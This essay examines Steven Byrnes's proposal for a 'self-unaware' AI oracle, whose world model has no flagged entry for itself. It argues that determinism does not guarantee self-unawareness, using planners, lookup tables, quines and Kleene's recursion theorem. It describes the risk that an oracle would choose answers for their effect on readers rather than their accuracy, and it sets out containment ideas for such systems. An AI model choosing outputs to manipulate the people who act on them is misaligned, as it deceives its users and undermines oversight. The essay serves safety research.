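# Self-aware and self-unaware systems: can a deterministic computation lack self-reference?

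## What it means for a system to be self-aware or self-unaware

A self-unaware system is a computer system that models the world without marking anything in its model as itself. A self-aware system's model does single out the system or its actions. Steven Byrnes drew this distinction and coined the term "self-unaware" in a July 2019 blog post, *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*. He had begun studying the safety of artificial general intelligence in his free time that year, according to his *My work on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) safety*. He offered the post as "preliminary brainstorming", and it should be read that way, but its central distinction is still useful. Byrnes first wrote that any deterministic computation is self-unaware, then retracted the claim, and that mistake is useful too.

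Byrnes wanted to make a safe oracle. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an oracle as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. But people act on the answers, and a system that could foresee what they would do might choose its answers for their effects rather than their accuracy. Byrnes wanted to prevent this by leaving the concept of "me" out of the system's world model. The model would then have no special entry for the system's own outputs, so no plan could start from them.

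Replying to a commenter, Byrnes traced the danger to two pieces of knowledge. The first is about the system's own workings, such as the fact that it wrote a 0 into some register of the computer's memory. The second is about what follows in the world, such as the programmers seeing the register and changing their behaviour. A system with both can learn how its own decisions cause events elsewhere. The commenter had suggested keeping the system's influence out of the data it learns from, which both thought would be very hard. Byrnes proposed leaving the data alone and cutting off the system's knowledge of its own workings.

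### World models, predictors and agents

A world model is the part of a system that represents how the world is and predicts what the system will observe. The survey *World Models* (2026) uses the term to cover both a compact representation of an environment and predictions of how that environment may evolve. Researchers tend to stress one or the other. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) distinguishes using such models to understand the present situation (what entities there are and how they relate) from using them to predict what comes next. Byrnes's distinction concerns understanding, since it depends on which entities a model contains, but he expected the model to come about through prediction.

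He described the procedure in *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* (2019), published about two weeks after the first post. A training program hides part of the data, has the system predict the hidden part from the rest, and adjusts the system when the prediction is wrong. To predict what a film of a falling rock will show a few seconds later, for example, the system needs to represent in some way that rocks stop when they reach the ground. With enough film and text, the system comes to contain a good deal of information about the world that nobody entered by hand.

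A system of this kind is a predictor, which LessWrong's reference page *Oracle AI* describes as taking a body of data and producing a probability distribution over possible future data. Byrnes had three predictors in mind. The first was a distant descendant of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model trained to guess the next word of a text. The second was an algorithm loosely modelled on the human neocortex. The third was an imaginary computer of unlimited power running Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that weighs every computable hypothesis about the data and favours the short ones.

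A reinforcement-learning agent learns from reward instead. As Ward (2025) explains in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, a reward function that represents a goal gives such an agent feedback, and the agent learns to adapt its behaviour accordingly. A robot that scores a point for every box it stacks will try out movements and come to repeat the ones that score. Some agents, which researchers call model-free, manage this with no world model at all. Others learn a model and consult it before they move. *Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?* (2025) gives the general form of a model with actions in it:

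$$P_\theta(s_{t+1} \mid s_{1:t},\; a_{1:t})$$

The formula gives the probability of the next state of the world, $s_{t+1}$, given the states up to the present step, $s_{1:t}$, and the agent's actions over the same steps, $a_{1:t}$. Here $\theta$ stands for the numbers adjusted in training. A plain predictor of text or film needs no term for actions and can use $P_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$, the probability of the next piece of data given the earlier pieces.

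A computation is deterministic if its program and input together fix its output, so running it twice on the same input gives the same result. Determinism doesn't require certainty about the world, so a predictor can use probabilities throughout and still be a deterministic computation. For example, a deterministic weather program that computes a 70 percent chance of rain from today's readings will compute 70 percent again if someone gives it the same readings tomorrow.

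### What the definition requires

Byrnes defined a system that builds a predictive world model as self-unaware if that model does not contain the system, any part of it, or any consequence of it as a "specially-flagged" entity.

Whether a system is self-aware depends on the flag. A world model is like a large table with a row for each thing it represents, such as a river, a minister or a computer. One row may describe the computer that stores the table, but that alone doesn't flag it. The row is flagged when the system handles it differently from the others, for instance by looking there to find out what its own next output will be. A register in the computer's memory would count as part of the system, and a printed answer and whatever its readers go on to do would count as consequences. A pocket calculator falls outside the definition because it has no world model that could contain or lack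 a flag.

As his example of a self-aware system Byrnes gave a traditional reinforcement-learning agent, because its models contain a special concept of "its own actions". The $a$'s in the formula above are that concept in its barest form. (The example has to mean an agent that has a world model. A model-free agent has nowhere to put the flag.)

His example of a self-unaware system, which he later withdrew, was any system that takes inputs, does a deterministic computation and returns an output. He reasoned that a computable function, correctly computed, has the same answer wherever the computation physically happens, and even if it never happens. The product of 17 and 23 is 391 whether it is computed on a laptop in Oslo, on a supercomputer in Mexico or not at all. The argument is somewhat appealing because it seems to leave no way for facts about the machine to affect the answer.

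Byrnes gave a more careful example in the comments, which he called possible but "not realistic". A program enumerates a vast collection of candidate world models by varying the parameters that describe what exists and how things relate. No candidate contains anything labelled "me" or "my actions". A separate controller starts by giving all the candidates equal probability. It then runs each one forward, checks the next bit of data, and shifts probability towards the candidates that predicted it. After 100,000 years of video and every document ever written, the controller outputs the best candidate. All the learning happens in the controller, which only applies the candidates' rules, so no candidate needs an entry for the process that is selecting it. Byrnes did not know whether a practical system could keep the controller and the world models so strictly separate. Another commenter thought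 that nobody knew how to build such a system, and that the predictors Byrnes had named would probably not be examples of one.

### The supercomputer in Mexico

Suppose a self-unaware system running on a supercomputer in Mexico reads in the news that a new AI research project is using that supercomputer. The system may add the machine, the project, and the people who work there to its world model. On Byrnes's account, it still does not conclude that the project is "me", because the model has no "me" to match the project to. The model also does not include what the system is doing at a given moment, such as consolidating its knowledge of anthropology.

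Byrnes himself found this unintuitive, but an example he gave in the comments makes it easier to understand. The model lacks the belief that it is a predictive world model, "probably implemented on some physical hardware somewhere". That belief doesn't specify where the hardware is, but a system that held it could treat every news story about an AI project as evidence about where it is running. It could compare these stories with whatever else it represents about itself and narrow down the candidates. A system without the belief would take the story about Mexico as information only about Mexico.

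Byrnes argued that no amount of third-person information yields a first-person perspective, and compared this to Hume's claim that no "ought" follows from an "is". This looks right for the news story, which describes a project but does not link that project to the reader. It is much less clear that nothing else could supply the link. One commenter observed that a system that affects the world can often predict the world better if it has the information that it does, so training that rewards good prediction might favour the belief that Byrnes wanted to keep out.

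### Asking questions of a system with no "me"

Nobody can just ask a self-unaware system a question, because its world model does not represent the system as a thing with an input and an output. A typed question is one more piece of data, and nothing in the model corresponds to giving a helpful reply. Byrnes's solution was to have programmers write ordinary, unintelligent code that searches the world model and prints what it finds. To look for a cancer cure, the code would search for the least improbable scenario in which someone discovers one within ten years.

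In symbols, let $P(s)$ be the probability that the world model assigns to a scenario $s$, and let $C$ be the set of scenarios that include such a discovery. The code returns

$$s^* = \arg\max_{s \in C} P(s)$$

which is the member of $C$ with the highest probability. "Least improbable" is a fair name for it, because any one detailed story about the next ten years is very unlikely to come true. The result might be a story in which a university scientist is testing immune therapy X, colleagues combine it with blood therapy Y, and the two together cure all cancers. The code writes this to disk and stops. People then go and combine X and Y themselves. With GPT-2, Byrnes noted, a cruder version would be to type the start of a sentence about scientists in 2030 who have finally discovered a cure for cancer, and to see how the model completes it.

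The search compares only how likely scenarios are, whereas an agent choosing its words would compare possible outputs by what would happen if people read them.

Byrnes considered how this could fail. A scenario's description could meet the condition but leave out a disaster. For example, the events that cure cancer might also start a plague that wipes out humanity, and the description might skip the plague as an irrelevant detail. He suggested moving on to the second most probable scenario, checking that the probabilities are not extremely small, and running further queries about the therapy's effects on lifespan, on the environment and inside the cell. He thought the answers might be imperfect but would not be manipulative. That confidence depends on the world model not flagging its own output channel. If it did, the same query would need some other defence against manipulation.

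A second round of questions complicates this. Suppose the cure works, and the system keeps reading the newspapers, which are now full of stories about the famous oracle in Mexico. The code then searches for a cure for Alzheimer's disease. The most likely scenario may well be one in which scientists in Mexico get the treatment from their oracle. To fill in the rest, the system has to predict the oracle's output as it would predict anything else in the world, using published descriptions and perhaps the oracle's source code. The prediction will be rough, and Byrnes saw no reason to expect it to match the system's actual output. His fix was to restrict $C$ to scenarios in which a group with no access to any AI oracle finds the cure.

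### Four meanings of one word

By this point the oracle in Mexico contains a fairly detailed model of the oracle in Mexico, yet by the definition it is still self-unaware. This sounds contradictory because "self-awareness" ordinarily has many meanings. *AI Awareness* (2025) uses the term for agency, body ownership, self-recognition, the sensing of inner bodily states, awareness of the limits of one's knowledge, and autobiographical memory. Giving four of the possible meanings separate names helps us work out what a deterministic computation can and cannot have.

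Self-reference is the least demanding of these properties. A sentence or program refers to itself if it contains or uses a description of itself. The sentence "This sentence has five words" and a program that prints its own source code are both examples. Neither has a world model, so neither can be self-aware in Byrnes's sense.

Self-representation requires a world model containing something that in fact stands for the system. The oracle's entry for the Mexican project is one example. Byrnes gave a purer example two years later in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* (2021), which describes a neural network that learns by predicting the frames of a data stream. The internal activations recorded while it processes one frame become part of what it must predict at the next. Byrnes likened this to holding up a mirror. The network would probably learn to predict some simple patterns in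 its own activity and keep failing to predict others. It would quite literally be modelling itself, yet it might treat the activations as just more data to predict, a stance Byrnes described in the comments as "trying to understand the universe from outside it".

Self-identification, which the mirror does not supply, is a link by which a system treats one represented thing as itself, so that facts about that thing affect what the system computes or does. In Ward's example, an AI system has the information that certain systems should send their users regular updates but lacks the information that it is one of them, so it sends none. Ward calls this missing information self-location. He distinguishes it from introspection, from the ability to evaluate and change one's own aims, and from knowledge of facts about oneself, which a language model can pick up from its training data like any other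 facts. Byrnes's flag is a self-identification, though it can be a minimal one. A robot whose model reserves a slot for the robot's own next movement has the flag even if the model contains nothing about what a robot is.

The distinction between self-aware and self-unaware systems does not depend on conscious experience. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, built a framework for assessing whether AI systems are conscious. Their illustrative assessments of current language models ranged from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on which theories of consciousness one finds credible and how one reads the evidence, and they warn against treating this as an empirically established range. An engineer could in principle determine whether a world model has a flagged entry without settling whether the system is conscious, by inspecting how the model is organised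 and what the rest of the system does with it.

In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, Byrnes called using the term "self-awareness" his "first and biggest mistake", because he had meant something quite different from what anyone would understand by it. He replaced it with terms for whether a computing step happens because of its anticipated effects in the outside world. He had lost enthusiasm for the self-unaware design much earlier. In *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, he thought self-unawareness was "entirely unnecessary" for a safe oracle and suspected that it would make for a worse world model, because it seems useful for a system to keep track of how it came to believe something.

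The example about deterministic computation needs clarifying regardless of what happens to the oracle. Byrnes's reason for it conflated the idea that the program and its input determine the answer with the idea that the answer is the same wherever the program runs, or even if it never runs. Can a computation whose output is fixed in this way still have a world model with a special entry for itself? Does the fact that a particular machine, in Mexico or anywhere else, is running the computation affect that entry?

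## Why determinism seemed to rule out self-awareness, and why it does not

If every deterministic computation were self-unaware, as Byrnes first claimed, a self-unaware oracle would be easy to build. Programmers could be confident that nearly any ordinary program had no special entry for itself. Byrnes drew roughly this conclusion in *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, remarking that the computable functions (those a program can work out in finitely many steps) are a big space to explore.

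His reason fits in one parenthesis and leaves some steps to the reader. A fuller version goes like this:

1. When a machine correctly computes a function, the output depends only on the function and the input. Any other machine would give the same output, and the function has that value even if no machine ever computes it.
2. So the output carries no information about which machine produced it, or whether any machine did.
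3. A system whose output carries no such information does not know of itself.
4. So any system that takes an input, does a deterministic computation and returns an output is self-unaware.

Premises 2 and 3 are a reconstruction. Byrnes went straight from premise 1 to the conclusion, but something like them has to connect the two. Premise 1 is true, and premise 2 is true except for information that arrives with the input, but the argument fails at premise 3.

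Under Byrnes's definition, whether a system is self-aware depends on what its world model contains. Premise 3 instead makes it depend on whether the output would differ from one machine to another. A weather program shows how different these conditions are. If the program is deterministic and its input is fixed, say to this morning's readings, its output will be the same whether or not the Rhine floods tonight. By the standard of premise 3, the program therefore counts as unaware of the Rhine. But its model may well have a detailed entry for the Rhine, which came from the readings or the programmers. An entry for the program itself could come from the same sources.

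Later in the comments, Byrnes distinguished "Algorithm Land", where variables and functions are, from the "Real World", where atoms are. When a computer sorts a list, numbers change places in Algorithm Land while transistors switch in the Real World. Determinism keeps the Real World from affecting Algorithm Land except through the input, but it doesn't limit what Algorithm Land can contain. Byrnes himself described world-modelling programs as having a partial, low-resolution copy of the Real World in Algorithm Land. Because the computer running the program is part of the Real World, the copy can include that computer, and the program can handle that part of the copy differently from the rest.

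Premise 1 even lends some support to the opposing view. A deterministic program with a fixed input goes through the same intermediate steps and reaches the same output on every machine. If the program consults a flagged entry for its own next output when it runs in Oslo, it does so in Mexico too. Determinism therefore guarantees that the flag is present in every such run or in none, but does not settle which.

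### The reinforcement-learning objection

A commenter on the post disputed the conclusion, pointing out that Byrnes's own example of a self-aware system, a traditional reinforcement-learning agent, could be a deterministic computation. Such an agent is a program, and the program is turned into machine instructions that follow the chip maker's deterministic specification. The same agent would then be both self-aware and self-unaware.

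Another commenter replied that graphics processors, the chips that run most neural networks, aren't deterministic. The first commenter agreed and changed "is" to "could be", but thought the correction was irrelevant to the point. That seems right. Many agents choose some of their movements at random to explore, but a programmer can replace the randomness with a pseudorandom generator, which produces a fixed sequence of random-looking numbers from a starting number called a seed. If the seed is part of the input, the agent is deterministic. Its model still has a concept of its own actions, because the programmer changed only where the random numbers come from.

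The commenter also objected that the argument seemed to be "proving too much", because it would prove that humans are not deterministic systems. People have models of the world in which their own actions have a special place. If no deterministic computation can have such a model, then either human brains are not deterministic or what they do is not computation. One of these may be true, but whether brains are deterministic is a question about physics and biology. The fact that a calculation gives the same result on every computer should not be enough to settle it.

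Someone who believes that brains are partly random may not mind this result, but the argument has an odd consequence even for them. It makes determinism the obstacle to self-awareness, so adding a coin flip to a pocket calculator would remove that obstacle, even though the calculator would still have no model of the world, let alone one that includes the calculator.

### Does it matter that an agent keeps receiving input?

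Byrnes answered that he had described his example badly. He had meant a computation that receives no new input after it starts, unlike a traditional reinforcement-learning agent, which alternates between computing and receiving new input that depends on its actions and its environment. He edited the post to say "with no further inputs from the environment". The revised claim doesn't directly rule out self-awareness in humans, who take in new input all the time. It also seems to describe a real difference between an oracle and a robot.

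The difference largely disappears once the agent's whole history counts as its input. Let $o_t$ be what the agent observes at step $t$ and $a_t$ what it does in response. A deterministic agent is then a function $f$ with

$$a_t = f(o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

which takes everything that has happened so far and returns the next action. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats the other side of such an exchange in the same way. In its example a man named Alexei is playing a video game, and the game is a function from a sequence of button presses to a sequence of pixels on the screen. Nobody would say that the game stops being a function because Alexei presses the buttons one at a time. The same goes for a player that is itself a program.

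An engineer could build the agent that way, so this is more than a change of notation. The program for the robot that earns a point for every box it stacks could save a log of every camera image and every movement, and shut down after each movement. To get the next movement, the engineer would restart the program and give it the log. The program would read the log, work out what the robot's arm could do and which movement would probably stack a box, and return that movement. It would receive no further input from the environment during the run, so each run would fit Byrnes's revised description of a self-unaware system. Yet in each run the program would use a model with a special place for the robot's own movements.

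The revised claim is about any computation without further input, which includes a single run. A defender could reply that the agent is the whole series of runs, which does receive new inputs. But the engineer could copy the log to a second computer and run the program there only once. That computer would use the same model, with the same special place for movements, without ever having had any exchange with the environment.

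Byrnes's reply is right that an agent that acts and then observes the results can learn what its own movements do, which is hard to learn otherwise. However, a program can also receive the results as a finished log, or a programmer can write the model by hand, so that the program has its special entry before it has observed anything. A handwritten model is a counterexample to another suggestion in the comments, that a lack of feedback loops containing information about the agent would be sufficient for self-unawareness. That lack may be close to sufficient for a system that learns everything from data, but not for one that starts with a model of its own actions.

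In *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, Byrnes proposed that engineers choose the training data and its order before training begins, freeze the world model afterwards, and allow the system only to answer questions, not to request more data. These rules limit the system's chances to act and to learn from the results. Byrnes hoped they would make an oracle safe even if it was self-aware, so he no longer relied on a lack of input to prevent self-awareness.

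### The withdrawal

*The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* still contains the original example, followed by a correction. Byrnes wrote that, on second thought, the claim was wrong by the definition of self-unawareness he used everywhere else in the post. He referred readers to his examples of the supercomputer in Mexico and the system studying anthropology, which he thought described his idea better. He didn't explain the conflict in the note, but it is presumably the one the commenter found, that the same agent could be an example of both kinds of system.

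At about the same time, Byrnes corrected a second example, in which the imaginary computer runs Solomonoff induction on all the data on the internet. He had answered with an emphatic no to the question of whether the resulting model would contain the statement that it is such a computer. The commenter gave a technical reason why he might be right. Solomonoff induction considers only computable hypotheses and is not itself computable, so it can't be one of its own hypotheses. Both of them thought this missed the point. Byrnes observed that systems with some sense of self, himself included, don't generally have perfect models of themselves, so a rough self-model would be enough.

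Byrnes eventually corrected this, saying that the computer chooses a predictive algorithm and that the question is whether the chosen algorithm is self-unaware, which is "not so obvious". His mistake about Solomonoff induction was similar to his mistake about determinism. In both cases he had drawn a conclusion about the contents of a world model from something outside it. For Solomonoff induction, this was the procedure that selects the model, and for determinism, it was the relation between inputs and outputs.

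### Two programs that compute the same function

A small example shows how little the relation between inputs and outputs settles. A program controls a lever in a box. At each turn it receives one of two percepts, a bell or silence, and it then does one of two things, press the lever or wait. Food may or may not arrive, with these chances:

| | Press | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| **Bell** | 0.9 | 0.2 |
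| **Silence** | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The first program is a planner. It stores all four numbers. When the bell rings, it supposes that it presses and reads off 0.9, then supposes that it waits and reads off 0.2. It compares the two and presses. After silence the same procedure gives 0.1 for pressing and 0.3 for waiting, so it waits. If $p$ is the percept and $a$ the action, the planner computes

$$f(p) = \arg\max_{a} P(\text{food} \mid p, a)$$

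which is the action that gives food the higher chance after that percept. Nothing in this procedure is random, so the planner is deterministic.

The second program is a lookup table with two lines. The first line is "if bell, press" and the second is "if silence, wait".

Both programs compute the same function, since $f(\text{bell})$ is press and $f(\text{silence})$ is wait in each. Nobody who saw only percepts and actions could tell them apart. They also collect food at the same rate, which is $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.6$ per turn if the bell rings half the time.

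But only the planner represents its actions. Its model of the box includes a variable for its next action, and the planner tries different values of that variable before choosing one. This fits a commenter's definition on Byrnes's post, which says that an agent has available actions, a world model with a free parameter for the action, and a criterion that ranks actions by what the model predicts. For the planner, the free parameter is $a$ and the criterion is the chance of food. The lookup table can produce the same actions, but it makes no predictions about food and has no parameter to vary.

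A third program has a world model, unlike the one that resembles a pocket calculator, so comparing it with the planner may seem fairer. It learned to predict films of a well-trained rat in the same kind of box, and its fairly rich model contains the bell, the lever, the food and the rat. After a bell it gives a probability of 0.95 that the rat presses the lever next, and after silence 0.95 that the rat waits. An engineer connects its most probable prediction to the lever, so this program also presses after a bell and waits after silence. But the actions in its model are the rat's, and the program doesn't compare their results in order to choose one. It is self-unaware in the strict sense, although it computes the same function as the planner.

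The programs can also differ in how they came to behave as they do. Byrnes distinguished two ways a system can come to take actions with good consequences. In what he called level-2 optimization, the system takes such actions more often than chance from the start, because it uses foresight and planning. In level-1 optimization, it does no better than chance at first but tends to repeat a good action after stumbling on one, as a population of bacteria does when it evolves. The planner presses at the first bell it receives. A trial-and-error learner would press and wait at random for a while, get food more often from some combinations than from others, and settle into the two lines of the lookup table. An observer who arrived after that would see the same behaviour in both.

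A decent objection to all this is that the planner and the lookup table may never have computed the same function. Suppose someone rewires the box so that pressing after a bell brings food only one time in ten, and tells the planner. The planner switches to waiting, while the lookup table goes on pressing. The two may have seemed to compute the same function only because the example kept the chances fixed. The right function to consider would then take the four chances as inputs along with the percept, and self-awareness could be a property of that larger function after all.

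But a larger lookup table can match the planner there too. If each of the four chances can be any of the eleven values 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, there are $11^4 = 14{,}641$ ways to set them. With two percepts, that makes 29,282 rows. Someone could fill in the right action for every row, with a fixed rule for ties, and the table would switch to waiting just when the planner does, without predicting or comparing anything. Such a table exists for any finite set of inputs.

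The objection does show why behaviour can be good evidence. Tables grow so fast that one covering every sequence of twenty bells and silences already needs over a million rows, and nobody could write one for all the situations a person or a robot might meet. When a system copes well with many situations its makers did not foresee, we can reasonably guess that it does some planning. That is an inference from what the system does to how it probably works, and it can be wrong, as it would be for the program that imitates the rat.

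So self-awareness in Byrnes's sense depends on how a system computes a function, not just on which function it computes. Asking whether a function is self-aware is a bit like asking whether the number 391 is a multiplication. This view fits one of Byrnes's proposals in the post, which was to mark some variables in a program as part of the world model and others as self-knowledge, then formally verify that the two never mix. An engineer could do that check only with the program's code, not with a complete list of its inputs and outputs.

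### What the invariance does prove

Premise 1 remains true, so two machines that correctly run the same deterministic computation on equal inputs give equal outputs. Nobody can tell from the output which machine produced it, unless the input gives some indication.

In symbols, let $F$ be the function, $X$ the input, $Y = F(X)$ the output and $M$ the machine that did the work. Then

$$P(M = m \mid X = x,\; Y = F(x)) = P(M = m \mid X = x)$$

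The left side is the probability that machine $m$ did the computation, given both the input and the output. The right side is the same probability given only the input. The two are equal because anyone who knows the function and the input could work out the output without learning anything about the machine.

Suppose a job is equally likely to run on a computer in Oslo or one in Mexico. If the input is "17 × 23", the output 391 leaves the probability of each location at one half. Now suppose the input also includes the machine's last error message, which is in Spanish in 90 percent of runs on the Mexican computer and 10 percent of runs on the Oslo computer. Given a Spanish message, the probability that the job is running in Mexico is 0.9, and a deterministic program can calculate and print this. The output now carries information about the machine, but all of that information came from the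 input. When the Oslo computer receives a Spanish message, its program also prints that it is probably in Mexico.

"Input" must include everything the computation reads, such as a clock, a random seed and memory left over from earlier runs, so two robots that started with the same program may soon have different inputs. The result also assumes that the machines compute correctly. Byrnes noted that a race condition, in which the output depends on which of two processes finishes first, could leak information about the hardware into the world model.

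Within these limits, the invariance blocks one kind of self-knowledge, namely knowledge of facts that differ between runs with equal inputs, such as the machine's location or the time of the run. A program that always prints "this computer is in Mexico" will be right on some machines and wrong on others, and nothing in the computation can correct it.

Other facts about a system are the same in every run. Wherever the planner runs, it chooses between pressing and waiting by comparing chances of food. A program could store both facts about itself and be right on every machine. It could even store the belief that Byrnes wanted to keep out of his oracle, that it is a predictive model running on physical hardware somewhere. That belief is true whenever the program is running. The mathematical function would have the same value if no machine had ever run the program, but then no system would hold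 the belief falsely.

A system can therefore have a special place for its own actions without any information about where it is, as the planner does. The commenter who defined agents by their free parameter made the converse point, that putting "I am running on this specific computer" into a system's memory wouldn't make it an agent. The invariance limits what a deterministic system can learn about its location without help from its input, but not what it can represent about its own actions or code. A program can obtain its own code without examining the machine.

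## How a deterministic program can describe itself

A program can contain a complete description of its own code, but not by directly quoting its entire text. Suppose a programmer tries to write a program that prints its own text, using a print command followed by the text in quotation marks. The quoted text must also include the print command and the quotation marks. Adding them makes the whole program longer by the same amount, so the quotation is always shorter than the program.

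The way out is to use one piece of text twice, which also works in English:

> Write out the following words, then write them again in quotation marks: "Write out the following words, then write them again in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this command writes out the whole command, including the quoted part. The unquoted words are the instruction, and the quoted copy is the text it works on.

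### A program that prints itself

Douglas Hofstadter named programs of this kind quines, after the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine. Here is a short one in the programming language Python:

```
s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)
```

The program is 31 characters long and consists of two commands. The first stores the sixteen characters between the quotation marks, called the template here, under the name `s`. The second prints the result of `s%s`. When a percent sign stands between two pieces of text, Python fills the gap in the left one with the right one, and here both are the template. In the template, `%r` marks the gap, and Python puts quotation marks around whatever it inserts there. Python turns `%%` into a single percent sign and copies every other character unchanged.

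| Template characters | What Python does | Output | Length so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2: `s=` | copies them | `s=` | 2 |
| 3–4: `%r` | inserts the template in quotation marks | `'s=%r;print(s%%s)'` | 20 |
| 5–12: `;print(s` | copies them | `;print(s` | 28 |
| 13–14: `%%` | writes one percent sign | `%` | 29 |
| 15–16: `s)` | copies them | `s)` | 31 |

Joined together, the pieces in the output column are the program. (Python also ends the line after printing, so the match is exact if the program's file ends with a line break.)

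The quine takes no input and never reads its own source file. It is deterministic, so it prints the same 31 characters every time it runs. It makes no statement, so whether it "refers" to itself depends a little on how we use the word. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) notes a broader use that covers a picture containing a copy of itself, and a quine fits that use well.

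### Kleene's recursion theorem

The trick also works in other languages and for tasks other than printing. Stephen Kleene proved a general result, his second recursion theorem, in 1938. It is easiest to apply in a form due to Hartley Rogers.

Programs are texts, so a procedure can take one program's text and return another's. Let $f$ be any such procedure that a computer can carry out and that always finishes (a total computable function). It might add a line to every program or delete every second line. If the result is gibberish, we count it as a program that never gives an answer. Write $\varphi_e$ for the function that program $e$ computes. The theorem is that for every such $f$ there is a program $e$ with

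$$\varphi_e = \varphi_{f(e)}$$

The texts $e$ and $f(e)$ may differ, but the two programs behave the same way on every input. This implies that quines exist. Let $f(p)$ be a program that prints the text $p$. Then $e$ behaves like $f(e)$, so it prints $e$.

The proof takes only a few lines. For any program $x$, let $d(x)$ be the text of a program that does the following: "On input $y$, run $x$ on the text of $x$. If this gives a result, treat the result as a program and run it on $y$." Producing $d(x)$ only means writing $x$ into a fixed form, so $d$ always finishes, even when $x$ would run for ever. Now take a program $v$ that computes $f(d(x))$ from $x$, and let $e = d(v)$. Then

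$$\varphi_e = \varphi_{d(v)} = \varphi_{\varphi_v(v)} = \varphi_{f(d(v))} = \varphi_{f(e)}$$

The second equality holds by the definition of $d$, the third because $v$ computes $f(d(x))$, and the others by the definition of $e$. The important step is running $v$ on its own text, which corresponds to `s%s` in the quine.

A corollary makes the theorem useful to programmers. Let $g(x, y)$ be any computation that takes a program's text $x$ and an ordinary input $y$. For each $x$, a simple procedure can produce a program $f(x)$ that has $x$ written into it and computes $g(x, y)$ from $y$ alone. Applied to this $f$, the theorem gives a program $e$ with

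$$\varphi_e(y) = g(e, y)$$

So programmers can write any program as if it began with the line "let $x$ be the text of this program", and a mechanical procedure will turn it into a program that works without that line. For example, this small change to the quine produces a program that prints 41, the number of characters in its own text:

```
s='s=%r;print(len(s%%s))';print(len(s%s))
```

A programmer could give the planner that operates the lever its own text in the same way, without changing any of its choices.

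### A program that simulates itself

A program that has its own text can also run it, since many ordinary programs run other programs. But it cannot learn its answer in advance by simulating itself in full. Suppose its instructions are to obtain its own text, run that text on the present input until an answer appears, and print the answer. The simulated copy has the same instructions, so it starts a simulation too, as does the copy inside that one, and none of them ever reaches the print command.

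No program can simulate its own whole run step by step and then print the result, however it is written. Suppose the program finishes after $T$ steps. The simulation takes at least $T$ steps, and printing the result takes at least one more, so $T \geq T + 1$, which is impossible.

A program could follow the instruction "Print whatever this program prints" without contradiction by printing either 0 or 1. The method fails because it never produces either output.

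The argument covers only a complete, step-by-step simulation of the same program on the same input. A program can still run itself on a smaller input. For example, it can compute the factorial of 5 by running itself on 4 and multiplying the result by 5. It can also simulate its own first thousand steps and then stop.

### The contrary program

Another program might do the predicting instead. Let $P$ be a predictor that takes any program's text and an input, always finishes, and returns 0 or 1 as its guess at what the program will output. By the corollary there is a program $c$ with

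$$\varphi_c(y) = 1 - P(c, y)$$

The program $c$ obtains its own text, runs the predictor $P$ on it, and prints 1 if $P$ returns 0 and 0 if $P$ returns 1. $P$ is therefore wrong about $c$ on every input. Alan Turing used much the same idea to prove that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever finish.

The contrary program $c$ is an ordinary deterministic program, and no program defeats every predictor. Another predictor, $Q$, can get $c$ right by running it to the end and reporting what it prints. But if $Q$ always finishes, a programmer can use $Q$ to construct a different contrary program that $Q$ will get wrong, and the same is true of every predictor that always finishes.

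Philosophers usually discuss a version in which someone announces the prediction. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, imagines a box with a green light and a red light. If someone feeds it the prediction that it will flash green, it flashes red, and vice versa. Any device that can turn either of two inputs into either of two outputs can work this way, so determinism doesn't prevent anyone from building one.

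More knowledge doesn't help the predictor either, as *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) shows with the example of a stubborn voter. The predictor has to print 0 or 1 before a referendum, and the voter reads the printout and votes the other way. If $P$ is now the printed digit and $A$ the vote, a correct prediction requires $P = A$, but the voter's policy is $A = 1 - P$. No digit satisfies both. Now suppose the predictor prints 0 whenever it can't find a solution. Anyone who knows this rule, including the predictor, can work out that the vote will be 1, but the predictor can't print that answer because the voter would then vote 0.

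### Popper and MacKay on predicting oneself

Karl Popper argued in *Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics* (1950) that even classical physics limits prediction. According to Rummens and Cuypers, one of his arguments is that a physical predictor can't describe its own act of describing, or hold enough information about itself to predict itself accurately.

A quine shows that part of a program's code can fully describe the whole, since the whole code can be recovered from the template inside it. A limit on self-description is more plausible for the changing state of a machine's memory. A memory of ten bits has 1,024 possible states, but nine of those bits have only 512, so the nine can't hold a full description of every state the ten might be in. A quine avoids this problem because it only has to describe one text, which its author made repetitive for that purpose.

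Popper also drew on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness results, which show that a consistent formal system containing enough arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. He suggested that a computer couldn't predict whether, at some later time, it would be able to answer a question about the consistency of the information it then had. Rummens and Cuypers reply that someone could build a better predictor that responds to mathematical questions with an error message, which would be a perfectly predictable physical event. On this view, Gödel's results may limit what the machine can prove, but they don't make its behaviour unpredictable. Rummens and Cuypers add that Popper seems to have admitted that his arguments were not fully convincing.

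Donald MacKay's *On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice* (1960) considers what happens when a person is told a prediction of her own choice. Suppose Anna's brain is deterministic, and a scientist calculates that she will choose tea. If he tells her and she believes him, her brain will differ from the one he based his calculation on. He can try to allow for the change, but his new prediction will depend on her believing it. MacKay concluded that Anna's choice is "logically indeterminate" until she makes it, even if physical laws fix what she will do.

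Rummens and Cuypers read MacKay as counting a prediction as true only if it would hold whether or not Anna heard or believed it. They object that this is a very implausible notion of truth, and they seem to be right. Suppose the scientist seals his prediction in an envelope, Anna chooses tea, and she then opens the envelope. The prediction was true, even if she would have chosen coffee had she read it first. A correct forecast of sunshine doesn't become false because a volcano could have darkened the sky. MacKay's argument still supports a weaker conclusion, that there may be no prediction the scientist can give Anna with a guarantee that it will hold however she responds.

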